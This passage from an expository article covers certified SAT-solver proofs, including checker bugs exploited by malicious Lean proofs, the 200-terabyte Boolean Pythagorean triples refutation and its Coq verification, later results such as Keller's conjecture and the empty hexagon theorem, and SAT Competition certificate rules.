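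This weakens the argument that several checkers are unlikely to accept the same false proof. That argument works for accidental errors, but an attacker can look for a separate bug in each checker. Up-to-date versions of nanoda reject the proof, and in the release note of 28 July 2026, Lean's developers recommend that anyone who must handle malicious proofs upgrade. They also promise to invest in more independent checkers.

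Other bugs appeared at about the same time. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 describes a kernel bug that a malicious program could exploit only by running in the same process as the kernel. Later release notes describe another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted, though the developers think lean4lean would have rejected it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts substrings. Szeider's lrat-catcher uses native evaluation, which depends on such functions as well as on the kernel.

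This casts little doubt on the existing theorems about SAT checkers. To trigger the Collatz bug, someone had to build a definition for that purpose and send it directly to the kernel. A solver's certificate can't send definitions to the kernel, because the checker only reads it as data. The danger is greater when an untrusted author, human or machine, supplies the Lean proof itself.

### Feeding bad certificates to verified checkers

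Verified checkers have done well in tests with deliberate errors. Philipp's comparison of his two LRAT checkers included roughly 3,200 bad certificates, among them "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable and real proofs with damaged hints. Neither checker accepted any of them. The AI agent that coordinated his project also wrote five attacks, including an empty proof, an empty clause without hints and a misuse of the RAT pivot. A separate SAT solver confirmed that the formulas were satisfiable, and the verified checker rejected all five proofs.

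Philipp also tested altered programs, rather than altered certificates, to see whether verification would detect the changes. Of 492 altered versions that compiled, mostly of his checkers, 396 failed verification. Of the 96 that passed, 32 could only make a program reject more, and 10 did not change what the program did. Another 25 changed code for reading proofs, which can't cause a false acceptance because the checker tests whatever that code supplies. Five changed how the program reports its verdict, which the verification did not yet cover.

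The theorem already covers every possible certificate, so rejecting 3,200 bad ones adds little. The tests are more useful for the parts outside the theorem, such as the code that reads the formula, but they can catch only errors that somebody thought to test for, a limit Philipp acknowledges. Random corruption would also be very unlikely to produce anything like the Collatz file, which someone had tailored to bugs in two separate programs.

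A program can also pass its tests because the tests are weak. The program that reads bit-vector and floating-point queries in Philipp's system has no second version to compare it with, and his agents' tests found no errors in it. A reviewer then deliberately added 18 errors, and the same tests missed 15 of them. Three of those could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch all 18.

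## The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

In May 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle a question open since the 1980s. Their certificate took up almost 200 terabytes, which Lamb, in *Maths proof smashes size record*, compared with all the digitised text in the US Library of Congress. The previous largest proof was probably a 13-gigabyte one from 2014. According to CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016), a person would need 10 billion years to read the 2016 proof.

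### Graham's question

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. He offered $100 for the answer.

Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue avoids all-red triples, because the sum of two odd squares is even, but it leaves all-blue triples such as 6, 8 and 10. The best colouring found before 2016, by Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet, was valid for the numbers up to 7,664. Nobody knew whether a valid colouring of all the positive integers existed.

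Heule and colleagues proved that they can't. A valid colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825, and any valid colouring of all the positive whole numbers would include one for the first 7,825. Graham gave Heule the cheque.

Almost all the work went into the second half of the theorem, that no colouring works up to 7,825. A proof of this has to rule out 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. For the first half, Heule and Kullmann (2017) say in *The Science of Brute Force* that a simple search program can find a colouring up to 7,824 in about a minute, and a computer can check it in a second.

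### From triples to clauses

The formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5,  ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5

The first clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the second requires at least one to be blue. There are 9,472 triples with numbers up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. It contains only 6,494 variables because the other numbers aren't in any triple and can have either colour. A 19-line C program generated the formula.

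Heule and colleagues dropped any triple containing a number that belonged to no other triple. If a colouring satisfies all the other triples but gives this one a single colour, changing that number's colour fixes it without affecting the others. Dropping a triple sometimes left another number in only one triple, so they repeated the step until no such number remained. They removed 2,136 triples, which left 14,672 clauses and 3,745 variables. A DRAT certificate records these removals as deletions.

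Heule and colleagues also used the symmetry between the colours. Swapping red and blue everywhere turns one valid colouring into another, so they could safely assume that one chosen number is red. They chose 2520, which occurs in more triples than any other number, and added the one-literal clause x2520. Justifying this clause takes RAT steps, which they call "tricky" to write.

### Cube-and-conquer

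The remaining formula was still far too hard for an ordinary solver. A clause-learning solver concentrates on the variables involved in recent conflicts, which helps it find a short refutation quickly but is a weakness when none exists. Cube-and-conquer splits the formula into cases until each has a short refutation, then gives the cases to a clause-learning solver. A cube is the list of variable assignments that defines a case.

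Heule and Kullmann illustrate the splitting with an easier problem, colouring each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c and a and b are different. There are 512 colourings, but six cases rule them all out. In one case, 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red because 1 + 3 = 4. This makes 6 blue because 2 + 4 = 6, and then 7 and 9 must be red because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But then 2, 7 and 9 are all red, which is not allowed because 2 + 7 = 9.

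The choice of splitting variables largely determines the number of cases. For the triples problem, a "look-ahead" solver chose them. It sets a variable to true, propagates, and finds the three-literal clauses that have shrunk to two literals. The score is higher when there are more of these new two-literal clauses and when their literals are more likely to become false later. The solver then does the same with the variable set to false and multiplies the two scores, so a variable ranks high only if both cases become much simpler.

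Heule and colleagues estimated that the whole computation would take 300,000 processor-hours with the solver's usual settings. They adapted a scoring method designed for random formulas and tuned its three constants by hand, which reduced the total to about 35,000.

The first round of splitting produced exactly one million cubes in about 1,000 seconds. The solver stopped splitting a branch once the branch had about 3,000 two-literal clauses, so the cubes range from 12 to 49 literals. Splitting every branch 20 times would also have given about a million cubes, but some would have been much harder than others. In the second round, the look-ahead solver split each cube again, into billions of smaller cases in total. A modified version of the clause-learning solver Glucose solved each cube's smaller cases in order and kept what it had learned from one case to the next.

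| Stage | Average time per cube | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|
| second round of splitting | 79 s | 21,900 hours |
| solving | 48 s | 13,200 hours |
| checking with drat-trim | 61 s | about 16,000 hours |

The cubes are independent, so 800 processor cores could work on them in parallel, and the splitting and solving took about two days. Splitting helped more on some cubes than on others. In a random sample of five, cube-and-conquer reduced the time for one cube from 1,373 seconds with clause learning alone to 228 seconds, but for another only from 156 to 143.

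### Joining a million refutations

Each solver run proves only that the formula is unsatisfiable in one case. To combine these results, the certificate must restate each refutation as a claim about the whole formula. Let F be the simplified formula and φ a cube. If F and φ together imply a clause C, then F alone implies C ∨ ¬φ. The solver can therefore add the literals of ¬φ to every clause it learns. The empty clause at the end of its log then becomes ¬φ, which means that F has no solution in this case. The log also must not delete any clause of F, since the proofs for the other cubes still use them.

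The last part of the certificate shows that the cubes cover every possibility. In the small example with sums, the three cases in which 1 is blue give the first three clauses below:

```
x1 ∨  x3            not (1 blue, 3 blue)
x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨  x5      not (1 blue, 3 red, 5 blue)
x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x5      not (1 blue, 3 red, 5 red)

x1 ∨ ¬x3            resolve the second and third
x1                  resolve with the first
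```

The three cases in which 1 is red give ¬x1 in the same way, and resolving x1 with ¬x1 gives the empty clause. If a case were missing, one of these steps would lack a clause it needs. The proof for the million cubes works the same way, from the cases up the tree of splits to the root.

The complete refutation consists of three consecutive files. According to the project page, *Introduction for the general public*, the first file justifies the simplifications and is 2 megabytes, and the last shows that the cubes cover all cases and is 365 megabytes. The middle file contains the refutations of the cubes and makes up almost all of the 200 terabytes.

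Heule and colleagues generated and checked every refutation, but the compressed set took up 14 terabytes, too much to share. They published the cubes from the second round of splitting instead. These cubes form trees, so a file needs only one literal for each, and the archive takes up 68 gigabytes. It doesn't include the refutations, so anyone who wants to check the proof has to run the solver again on these cases, which takes about 13,000 processor-hours, and then check the results, which takes another 16,000. The archive lets them skip only the splitting, though that stage took the most computing time.

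### The verification in Coq

Drat-trim and other parts of the argument had not been formally proved correct. In *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017) remark that researchers usually pay little attention to whether a formula represents the original problem, because the translation usually seems obviously correct. Together with Joao Marques-Silva, they set out to prove every step in Coq. The table shows the gaps they listed and what they did about each.

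| Gap in the original argument | What they did in Coq |
|---|---|
| The question concerns all positive whole numbers, but the formula stops at 7,825 | Proved that a valid colouring of all the numbers would satisfy the formula for any upper limit |
| Nobody had discussed the correctness of the C program that wrote the formula | Wrote a new generator and proved that its formulas represent the problem |
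| The checker had no correctness proof | Wrote a checker and proved that it accepts only unsatisfiable formulas |
| The argument for splitting into cubes was informal | Proved that refuting every case, and the claim that no case applies, refutes the formula |
| Command-line tools combined formulas too large to inspect | Wrote verified code that builds the formula for each case |

They didn't claim that any of these gaps was an error. The new generator produced the same clauses as the original C program, apart from their numbering.

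They also replaced the certificate for the simplifications with ordinary mathematical proofs in Coq. These showed that changing the colour of a number that belongs to only one triple is harmless, and that any one number may be assumed red. The program removed triples using a list of numbers taken from the original proof. The list didn't need to be correct, because the program removed a triple only after confirming that the listed number occurred in no other triple. With the simplifications proved separately, the rest of the certificate needed only RUP steps, so the checker didn't have to support RAT.

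That left 1,000,001 formulas to refute, one for each cube and one for the claim that no cube applies. In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues rebuilt the refutations from the published cubes, which took 508 processor-days and produced 175 terabytes. A modified drat-trim took another 871 days to add hints, and the files grew to 389 terabytes. The verified checker took 2,608 days to check the refutations of the million cubes and accepted them all. It needed at most 67 megabytes of memory because it read each file a little at a time. Checking that the cubes cover every case took only 12 minutes.

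The check took 2,608 days mostly because it used code extracted from Coq. On 2% of the cubes, an unverified C program running the same algorithm was about 100 times as fast. The same check would take much less time with the faster verified checkers now available.

The verification still depends on Coq and on its translation of the proved functions into the programming language OCaml. The theorem in Coq shows only that Graham's colouring doesn't exist if all 1,000,001 formulas are unsatisfiable. The checker ran outside Coq, so people have to confirm for themselves that it ran on every formula and accepted each one. This leaves much less to trust than a solver, a checker and a million files.

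### The missing archive

Szeider reports that by August 2026 the link to the 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked, although the project page was still online. The scripts for the Coq verification download nearly 70 gigabytes from the same site, so they don't help. Unless someone provides a copy, nobody can rebuild the refutations that the two teams checked.

The theorem does not depend on the archive, because any accepted refutation of the formula would prove it again. The project page lists the million cubes from the first round as a separate file of only 129 megabytes, and someone could split them again. Solving and checking would then take about 51,000 processor-hours, compared with 29,000 using the archive. A new run could also stream its certificates into a verified checker without storing them. Until someone does such a run, readers have to rely on two published reports that the checks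 succeeded. A certificate is supposed to make such reliance unnecessary, but it can do so only while it remains available.

### A proof without understanding

The best-known criticism of the proof is a common objection to computer-assisted proofs, which Lamb summarises as "they may be correct, but are they really mathematics?" She writes that a proof based on theory seems better than "a computer ticking off possibilities" if mathematicians want to understand more rather than collect more facts. SciLogs' *The Biggest Mathematical Proof Ever* describes a similar disagreement about exhaustive computer proofs in general. Some people are dissatisfied because such proofs give no insight into why a theorem is true, while others reply that a valid proof answers the question.

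In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Heule recalls that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers called the Pythagorean triples proof "the most disgusting proof ever". Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* discusses Thomas Hales's computer proof about the densest way to stack spheres. In it, the philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad explains what mathematicians find missing from such proofs: "You are looking for the things to take away."

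The proof's creators largely agree with this description but disagree with the critics about how much it matters. In their paper they call solver proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Kullmann told Lamb that the solution gives no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible and doesn't address whether 7,825 has any special meaning.

Heule told Quanta Magazine that understanding in mathematics is "highly overrated" and that mathematicians undervalue trust. He argues that no mathematician understands all of mathematics, that they build on results reputable colleagues have checked, and that a machine-checked proof is more trustworthy than most proofs on paper. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts the theorem, especially after the Coq verification, but it doesn't answer Avigad's point. A mathematician who trusts a certificate gets only the theorem,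 without the method for solving other problems that they might have learned from reading a colleague's proof.

Heule (2018), in *Brute trust*, says the paper was mostly meant to show that solvers could use thousands of processors efficiently and produce proofs that others could check. He complains that Nature's coverage focused only on the size of the proof and reduced clever algorithms to "ticking off possibilities". He has a point about the algorithms, since no computer could check 2^7825 colourings one by one. But this defends the method of finding the proof and doesn't answer the critics' complaint, which is about what the proof explains.

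Heule and Kullmann also argue from engineering, where a proof that a chip has no fault is useful even if nobody understands it. They say that for safety and security, knowledge matters more than understanding, provided people can trust the answer. This is convincing for chips, where people want to know whether the design works, but less so for Graham's problem, because nothing practical depends on the colour of 7,825 and the main reason to study the question was to learn some mathematics.

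Heule and Kullmann's strongest argument is that the triples theorem may have no short proof. They call a short, provable statement "alien" if all its proofs are extremely long. Nobody knows whether the triples theorem is alien, but no other proof is known, not even one that shows the colourings must stop somewhere without saying where. If no short proof exists, people who insist on understanding the proof will never know the answer. Heule and Kullmann also consider it an important question why some simple statements have only long proofs. For instance, the sums problem has a short proof on paper that every colouring eventually fails, while the version with squares appears to be very hard.

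The Erdős discrepancy problem, about how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can be balanced, gives both sides some support. The 13-gigabyte proof from 2014 settled a special case. A year later, Terence Tao proved the general statement by hand, which Lamb calls "a much more satisfying resolution". This shows that a huge computer proof doesn't rule out a human one. But Tao's proof doesn't give the exact length, 1,161, at which balance becomes impossible in the special case, and Heule and Kullmann expect every proof of that number to be long. They think the triples problem could turn out the same way, with a readable proof that a limit exists but none that it is 7,825.

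They also suggest studying large proofs. In hardware problems, the input clauses that a refutation needs often show that most of the design was irrelevant. They admit this reveals little in colouring problems, where a refutation tends to need a large part of the formula. Heule has had more success shrinking proofs. In work on colouring the points of the plane, this helped him reduce a key example from 1,581 points to 553.

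The computation does provide a partial explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. Once 2520 is red, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5180 and 5865 are red, while 625 and 7800 are blue. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825²  and  625² + 7800² = 7825²

so 7825 can be neither red nor blue. Anyone can follow this last step. The reason those four numbers have fixed colours, however, is again a long computation. Most other numbers are much less constrained. Heule and colleagues found a solution that leaves more than 1,500 of the numbers in the formula free to take either colour.

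Heule and Kullmann found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 10 million with three colours, so if a limit exists for three colours, it is higher than that. They conjecture that a limit exists for every number of colours, but think it possible that nobody will ever be able to compute a proof for three.

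## Later large results and the problem of the right formula

A checked certificate proves that one particular formula is unsatisfiable. In the Pythagorean triples problem, the formula clearly matched the question because each triple became two clauses. Some later problems needed long arguments to get from the question to the formula, and a certificate does not cover those arguments.

### Schur numbers and Keller's cubes

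Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) uses a formula about as simple as the one for triples. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to m so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c. With five colours this is possible for m = 160 but not for m = 161. The compressed certificate takes up more than two petabytes, compared with 14 terabytes for the triples. A verified checker in ACL2 confirmed it in about 36 processor-years, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

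Keller's conjecture, from 1930, states that whenever identical cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them share a complete face. By 2002, mathematicians had proved it for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more. Joshua Brakensiek, Marijn Heule, John Mackey and David Narváez proved the remaining case, dimension seven, in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019). SAT Live's *Keller's conjecture for dimension 7 solved using SAT* (2020) reports that the certificates take up about 200 gigabytes and that an independent program checked them.

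The formula for dimension seven describes a set of 128 labels, each made of seven digits from 0 to 5. Any two labels must differ by exactly 3 in one position and also differ in another. The digits are a cube's coordinates, measured in thirds of its width, so a difference of 3 keeps two cubes from overlapping, and the other difference keeps them from sharing a face. In 2017, after a series of papers on tilings, Andrzej Kisielewicz proved that the conjecture holds in dimension seven exactly when no such set of labels exists.

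Brakensiek and colleagues also added clauses to rule out symmetric copies of the same arrangement. Such clauses are easy to get wrong, and Heule told Communications of the ACM that when a solver has a bug, it is typically because of "some symmetry breaking which is not sound".

### Turning points into true and false

The empty hexagon theorem needed even more geometry. It concerns sets of points in the plane with no three on a line. An empty hexagon is a convex hexagon whose corners belong to the set and that has no other point of the set inside it. Every ten such points contain an empty pentagon, but in 1983 Horton constructed arbitrarily large sets without an empty heptagon. By 2008, mathematicians knew only that the number of points needed to guarantee an empty hexagon was between 30 and 1,717. Heule and Scheucher proved in *Happy Ending* that 30 are enough. The computation took about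 17,300 processor-hours, and cake_lpr checked 180 terabytes of certificates as the solvers wrote them.

A Boolean formula can't contain real numbers such as a point's coordinates, so Heule and Scheucher recorded only how the points lie relative to one another. They numbered the points from left to right and used a variable o(a,b,c) for every three points a < b < c. The variable is true if c lies above the line through a and b, and false if it lies below. Thirty points give 4,060 of these orientation variables.

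The orientations determine whether a point lies inside a triangle. Suppose c is above the line through a and b, and point i is between a and b from left to right. Then i is inside the triangle if it is above the line ab and below the line ac, which in terms of the variables is

¬o(a,i,b) ∧ o(a,i,c)

Another variable, h(a,b,c), means that triangle abc contains no point of the set. Six points form an empty hexagon exactly when all 20 triangles they form are empty. The plain version of the formula therefore has a clause for each of the 593,775 sets of six points, requiring at least one of the 20 triangles to contain a point.

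The formula also needs some rules of geometry. For example, if c is above the line ab and d is above the line ac, then d is above the line ab:

o(a,b,c) ∧ o(a,c,d) → o(a,b,d)

These rules are incomplete, and most assignments that obey them don't correspond to any real set of points. This doesn't weaken the proof, because leaving out a rule only admits more candidates, and the refutation excludes all of them. A wrong extra clause could invalidate the proof by excluding a real set of 30 points that has no empty hexagon.

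A "satisfiable" answer would not have settled the question, because a satisfying assignment may not correspond to any set of points. Heule and Scheucher also proved that 24 points are enough to guarantee either an empty hexagon or a convex heptagon. For 23 points, the solver found millions of satisfying assignments, but Heule and Scheucher could not turn any of them into a set of points, and every one they tested provably matched no set of points.

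### The gaps between the geometry and the formula

Heule and Scheucher estimated that solving the plain formula would take about 1,000 processor-years. They reduced this to about two by choosing the cases by hand and rewriting the formula.

The most important change was to require fewer empty triangles. Take a convex hexagon with corners a, b, c, d, e and f in order, and suppose that the middle triangle ace is empty. If the outer triangle abc contains points, replace b by the one closest to the line ac. This gives a smaller hexagon in which that outer triangle is empty. After the same step for the other two outer triangles, the whole hexagon is empty. A clause can therefore forbid the hexagon by mentioning one triangle instead of 20. For the case where the corners run from left to right along an upward arch, the clause is

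o(a,b,c) ∨ o(b,c,d) ∨ o(c,d,e) ∨ o(d,e,f) ∨ ¬h(a,c,e)

Every such shortcut is another step that could be wrong. The 2024 paper supported its steps in different ways:

| Step | Support in the original paper |
|---|---|
| The orientation rule for "inside a triangle" matches the geometric meaning | taken for granted |
| The points can be sorted from left to right and also counterclockwise around the first one | proof on paper |
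| The clauses with one triangle follow from the plain formula | solver check for up to 12 points |
| The formula may leave out mirror images | certificate for up to 10 points |
| The 312,418 cases cover everything | solver check of the full problem |

*Happy Ending* calls the plain formula the "trusted encoding" because it had no machine-checked proof of correctness. The checks on small sets don't prove the formula correct for 30 points, but they are good evidence, since a mistake in a general rule would probably show up with 10 or 12.

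### The proof in Lean

Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) proved all the geometric steps in Lean in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*. They defined an empty hexagon using the convex hull from mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex region that contains them. In an empty hexagon, none of the six corners lies in the convex hull of the other five, and the hull of all six contains no other point of the set. They then proved that any set of 30 points without an empty hexagon would give an assignment that satisfies the formula.

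Much of the work went into showing that the points can be assumed to be in a standard order. The proof rotates the set so that no two points are directly above each other, moves the leftmost point to the origin, and sends every other point (x, y) to (y/x, 1/x), which preserves all orientations among those other points. The proof then sorts them, reflects the set if necessary, and puts the original leftmost point back in a suitable place.

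In this part of the original paper, Heule and Scheucher used the map (x, y) → (x/y, −1/y) and wrongly assumed that x/y increases as the points go counterclockwise around the origin. It decreases, for example from 2 at (2, 1) to ½ at (1, 2). Subercaseaux and colleagues also found a typo in the condition that rules out mirror images, although the program that wrote the formula used the correct condition. Both mistakes were in the symmetry breaking, the area Heule had warned about. Neither made the theorem false, but checking the certificate could not have revealed them.

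The proof is about the same Lean program that generates the formula, so there is no second version to compare by hand. In an earlier project, Filip Marić had verified a formula for the theorem that every 17 points contain a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. His verified program took so long to generate the formula that he wrote another in C++ and manually compared its code with the verified specification. The new program can produce a formula for the same theorem in under a second. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that the person who made the necessary change did not understand that part of the proof, but trusted the result because Lean had checked it.

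The formalisation took very experienced Lean users about 300 hours. They also solved the new formula from scratch and added cake_lpr's result to Lean as an axiom. Szeider objects to this unproved link.

Szeider tried to remove that axiom by solving the same 312,418 cases a third time and streaming all 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean. Every certificate passed, but he doesn't claim the final theorem, because of the contradictory axioms from the early version of his tool. He also took the formula as given, without connecting it to the Lean proof about points. Three computations and two verified checkers have confirmed that essentially the same formula is unsatisfiable, so there is little reason to doubt the theorem. But there is still no Lean proof of it that avoids the axiom for cake_lpr's verdict.

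### A wrong count of queens

A published result can also be wrong because the search program missed something. The queen domination problem is to find the smallest number of queens that can cover every square of an n × n chessboard, and the number of ways to place them. On a 4 × 4 board, two queens are enough, and they can be placed in 12 ways, or three if rotations and reflections count as the same.

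For the 16 × 16 board, the published number of ways was 43, but Rostami and Bright (2025) found 371 in *Queen Domination by SAT Solving*. They repeatedly used a SAT solver to find an arrangement and added a clause excluding it, until the formula became unsatisfiable. The certificate shows that no arrangement is missing from the list.

The earlier count came from UNIDOM, a specialised search program that produces no certificates. Rostami and Bright found that it could miss solutions when it divided the search among several processes. They noticed this by counting how often each square held a queen across all the solutions. These counts should have been symmetric, like the board, but they weren't. UNIDOM's author agreed with their analysis, though they are not certain that this bug caused the wrong number. OEIS, a standard online encyclopedia of number sequences, also listed the wrong count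 in its entry *Number of nonisomorphic solutions to minimal dominating set on queens' graph Q(n)*, and Szeider found it still there in August 2026.

Finding 44 different arrangements would be enough to show that 43 is too low, but showing that there is no 372nd requires a certificate. The checker for Rostami and Bright's certificates accepts, without proof, the clauses that exclude known arrangements, so a faulty clause could hide a solution. Szeider closed this gap when he repeated the counts in Lean. His theorem lists the arrangements explicitly, and Lean checks that the excluding clauses match the list. He confirmed the count of 371 and Rostami and Bright's new result that the 19 × 19 board has exactly 11 solutions.

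Researchers continue to use solvers for problems like these. Rostami and Bright mention verified certificates from 2025 for the Ramsey numbers R(3,8) and R(3,9), and a 2026 result on lattice paths that avoid k points on a line. Some new results don't need an "unsatisfiable" answer. In the weak version of Schur's problem, a and b must be different, and the conjectured limit for five colours had been 196 since the 1950s. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites Fred Rowley's announcement of a colouring of more than 200 numbers, and anyone can check such a colouring directly.

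### Statement, formula and refutation in one system

In five case studies of known results, Szeider carried out the whole verification in Lean. Each has a mathematical statement, a program that generates the formula, a proof that the statement is true if the formula is unsatisfiable, and a refutation imported from the solver's certificates. A mistake in the formula can therefore make one of the proofs fail, but it cannot make Lean accept a false statement.

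| What the Lean theorem states | Cases | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| R(4,4) = 18: among 18 people, four all know each other or four are all strangers, and 17 people are not enough | 1,024 | 85.5 GB |
| On a 19 × 19 board, every way of covering all squares with at most 10 queens is one of 11, up to symmetry | 262,144 | 566 GB |
| No 128 labels satisfy the conditions from Keller's problem | 21,557 | 773 GB |
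| w(2;3,17) = 279 | 770,893 | 2.78 TB |
| w(2;3,18) = 312 | 909,558 | 25.9 TB |

The last two are van der Waerden numbers. Every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 279 in red and blue contains three equally spaced red numbers or 17 equally spaced blue ones. The numbers from 1 to 278 can be coloured to avoid both, and Lean checks such a colouring directly. With 18 blue numbers instead of 17, the 279 becomes 312.

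For the queens problem, Szeider's solver read a file that omitted some always-true clauses. Lean therefore proves that every clause in the file either belongs to the correct formula or excludes a listed arrangement. Missing clauses don't matter, for the same reason that the hexagon formula could leave out rules of geometry.

The Keller case study proves a theorem about labels, not Keller's conjecture itself. The step from labels with digits 0 to 5 back to cubes depends on difficult mathematics in the earlier papers about tilings, which nobody had formalised. *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues, 2026) avoids those papers by using a simpler reduction, which Joshua Clune had formalised in 2023. This reduction allows coordinates in steps of 1/64 instead of 1/3, which makes the formula much larger, with 5.7 million clauses. The team improved the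 formula enough to solve it in 229 processor-hours, and checking took another 125.

They wrote the formula with trestle, a Lean library that combines each piece of a formula with a proof that it expresses what its author specified. Before symmetry breaking, the formula and its proof took only 150 lines. For the symmetries, they used certificates with substitution redundancy where possible and Lean otherwise. Proving a chain of symmetries in Lean was tedious because each new step had to preserve everything the earlier steps had fixed. One of the symmetries can't be expressed in the certificate format, so they had to prove it and every step before it in Lean.

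### What a person still has to read

Even when Lean checks every step, a person has to confirm that the final statement and the definitions it uses mean what they should. Marić had defined convexity in terms of orientations, so his readers had to work out that this matched ordinary geometry. Readers of Subercaseaux and colleagues only need to know what a convex hull is.

Readers also need to look at the list of axioms that Lean prints for a theorem, because an unexpected axiom could make any statement provable. Szeider's largest case study has too many axioms to read individually, so he recomputed the list from the compiled files and confirmed that it contained only Lean's standard axioms and one axiom for each run of the checker.

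For Keller's conjecture, the definitions that Gallicchio and colleagues use are short. In words, they are:

```
cube with corner c:    all points p with c_d <= p_d < c_d + 1
                       in every coordinate d
tiling:                a set of corners such that every point
                       lies in exactly one cube
sharing a face:        two corners differ by 1 in one coordinate
                       and agree in all the others
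conjecture for n:      no tiling of n-dimensional space is free
                       of cubes that share a face
```

If the "<" in the first definition were "<=", neighbouring cubes would both contain the points on their common boundary. No arrangement would then count as a tiling, so the conjecture would be trivially true in every dimension. Lean would still accept the proof, and all the certificates would still be valid.

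One way to catch such mistakes is to prove a statement that would be false under the wrong definition. Gallicchio and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conjecture fails in every dimension from eight upwards, starting from a tiling that Mackey found in 2002. That proof would have been impossible with "<=" in the definition.

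## Where certificates are checked in practice, and where they are not

A mathematician who publishes a solver result only has to check its certificate once. Engineers and programmers, who may call solvers thousands of times a day, mostly check certificates only when someone else, such as a contest organiser or a safety assessor, requires them.

### The SAT Competition's rules

The SAT Competition first required certificates in some tracks in 2013. The following year it settled on a single format, DRAT, the only one allowed by SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). A few runs that year produced certificates of over 100 gigabytes, the limit of local storage, so the organisers added a binary version of about a third of the size. Sources disagree about when certificates became compulsory in the main track for sequential solvers. Fazekas and colleagues date this to 2016, while SAT Competition's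 *Certified UNSAT* (2020) announces it as that year's rule for all entrants.

*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers gave drat-trim 45,000 seconds to check each certificate, nine times the solver's own limit, and then checked the result with cake_lpr. Because cake_lpr sometimes ran out of resources, an answer counted once drat-trim had accepted its certificate. Cake_lpr never rejected a proof that drat-trim had accepted. Four of the 64 submitted solvers printed invalid certificates, and the organisers moved them to a track with looser rules.

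Since 2023, entrants have been able to choose their checker. The choices that year were cake_lpr, GRAT, and VeriPB with CakePB, all of which end in a verified check. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Output Format* also lists a verified checker for substitution redundancy. The penalties have become stricter, as a table in Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, shows:

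| "Unsatisfiable" answer | Certificate | In 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | solver disqualified | solver disqualified |
| right | checker runs out of time | problem counts as unsolved | problem counts as unsolved |
| right | wrong | problem counts as unsolved | solver disqualified |

The organisers were lenient in 2023 because the new checkers were not yet mature, so a rejection could result from an error in the checker. The 2026 rules keep the stricter penalty. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* states that a solver is disqualified if the checker it selected finds one of its proofs incorrect.

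The rule about timeouts can change the ranking. In 2023 the organisers also produced a ranking that counted checker timeouts as solved, and awarded a special prize for it to BreakID-Kissat, a solver with symmetry breaking that was not in the top three under the normal rules. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no wrong certificates, but 44 checks ran out of time: 2 with GRAT, 17 with the cake_lpr toolchain and 25 with VeriPB. These counts are not failure rates, since different solvers used different checkers.

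Memory became a problem in 2025, when the SAT Competition's main track moved from machines with 128 gigabytes to machines with 30. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking failed on some big proofs. Tan and colleagues had recommended 80 gigabytes for the checker cake_lpr in competitions. The winning solver still solved 327 of the 400 problems.

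The ranking counts only the solver's time, and the competition's own tools work out the hints. An entrant therefore gains nothing in the ranking by writing hints, which may be one reason Kissat still prints DRAT. Codel and colleagues asked whether there should be a track that adds solving and checking time.

Compulsory certificates have not kept advanced techniques out of the main track. The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with a program that breaks symmetries, and solved 276 problems. Solvers whose techniques do not yet support certificates can enter an experimental track, where they win an award only if they beat one of the main track's top three. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* applies the same rules to AI-generated solvers, which compete for separate prizes. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment with specialised SAT solvers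 that has a stricter rule. Under its instructions, a solver must print "UNKNOWN" unless it can give a certificate that the chosen checker accepts.

### Contests without certificates

The parallel track, where the most powerful SAT solvers compete, requires a satisfying assignment for "satisfiable" answers but no proof for "unsatisfiable" ones. Froleyks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that proofs would be desirable there too, but that nobody knew how parallel solvers could log them efficiently.

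Schreiber's method of checking clauses while a distributed solver runs now has a formally verified implementation, ImpCake. *FMCAD'26* (2026), from SAtRes, the research group in Karlsruhe that develops the parallel solver Mallob, describes ImpCake as the first of its kind. The group's *TACAS'26* (2026) announces an extension to incremental solving.

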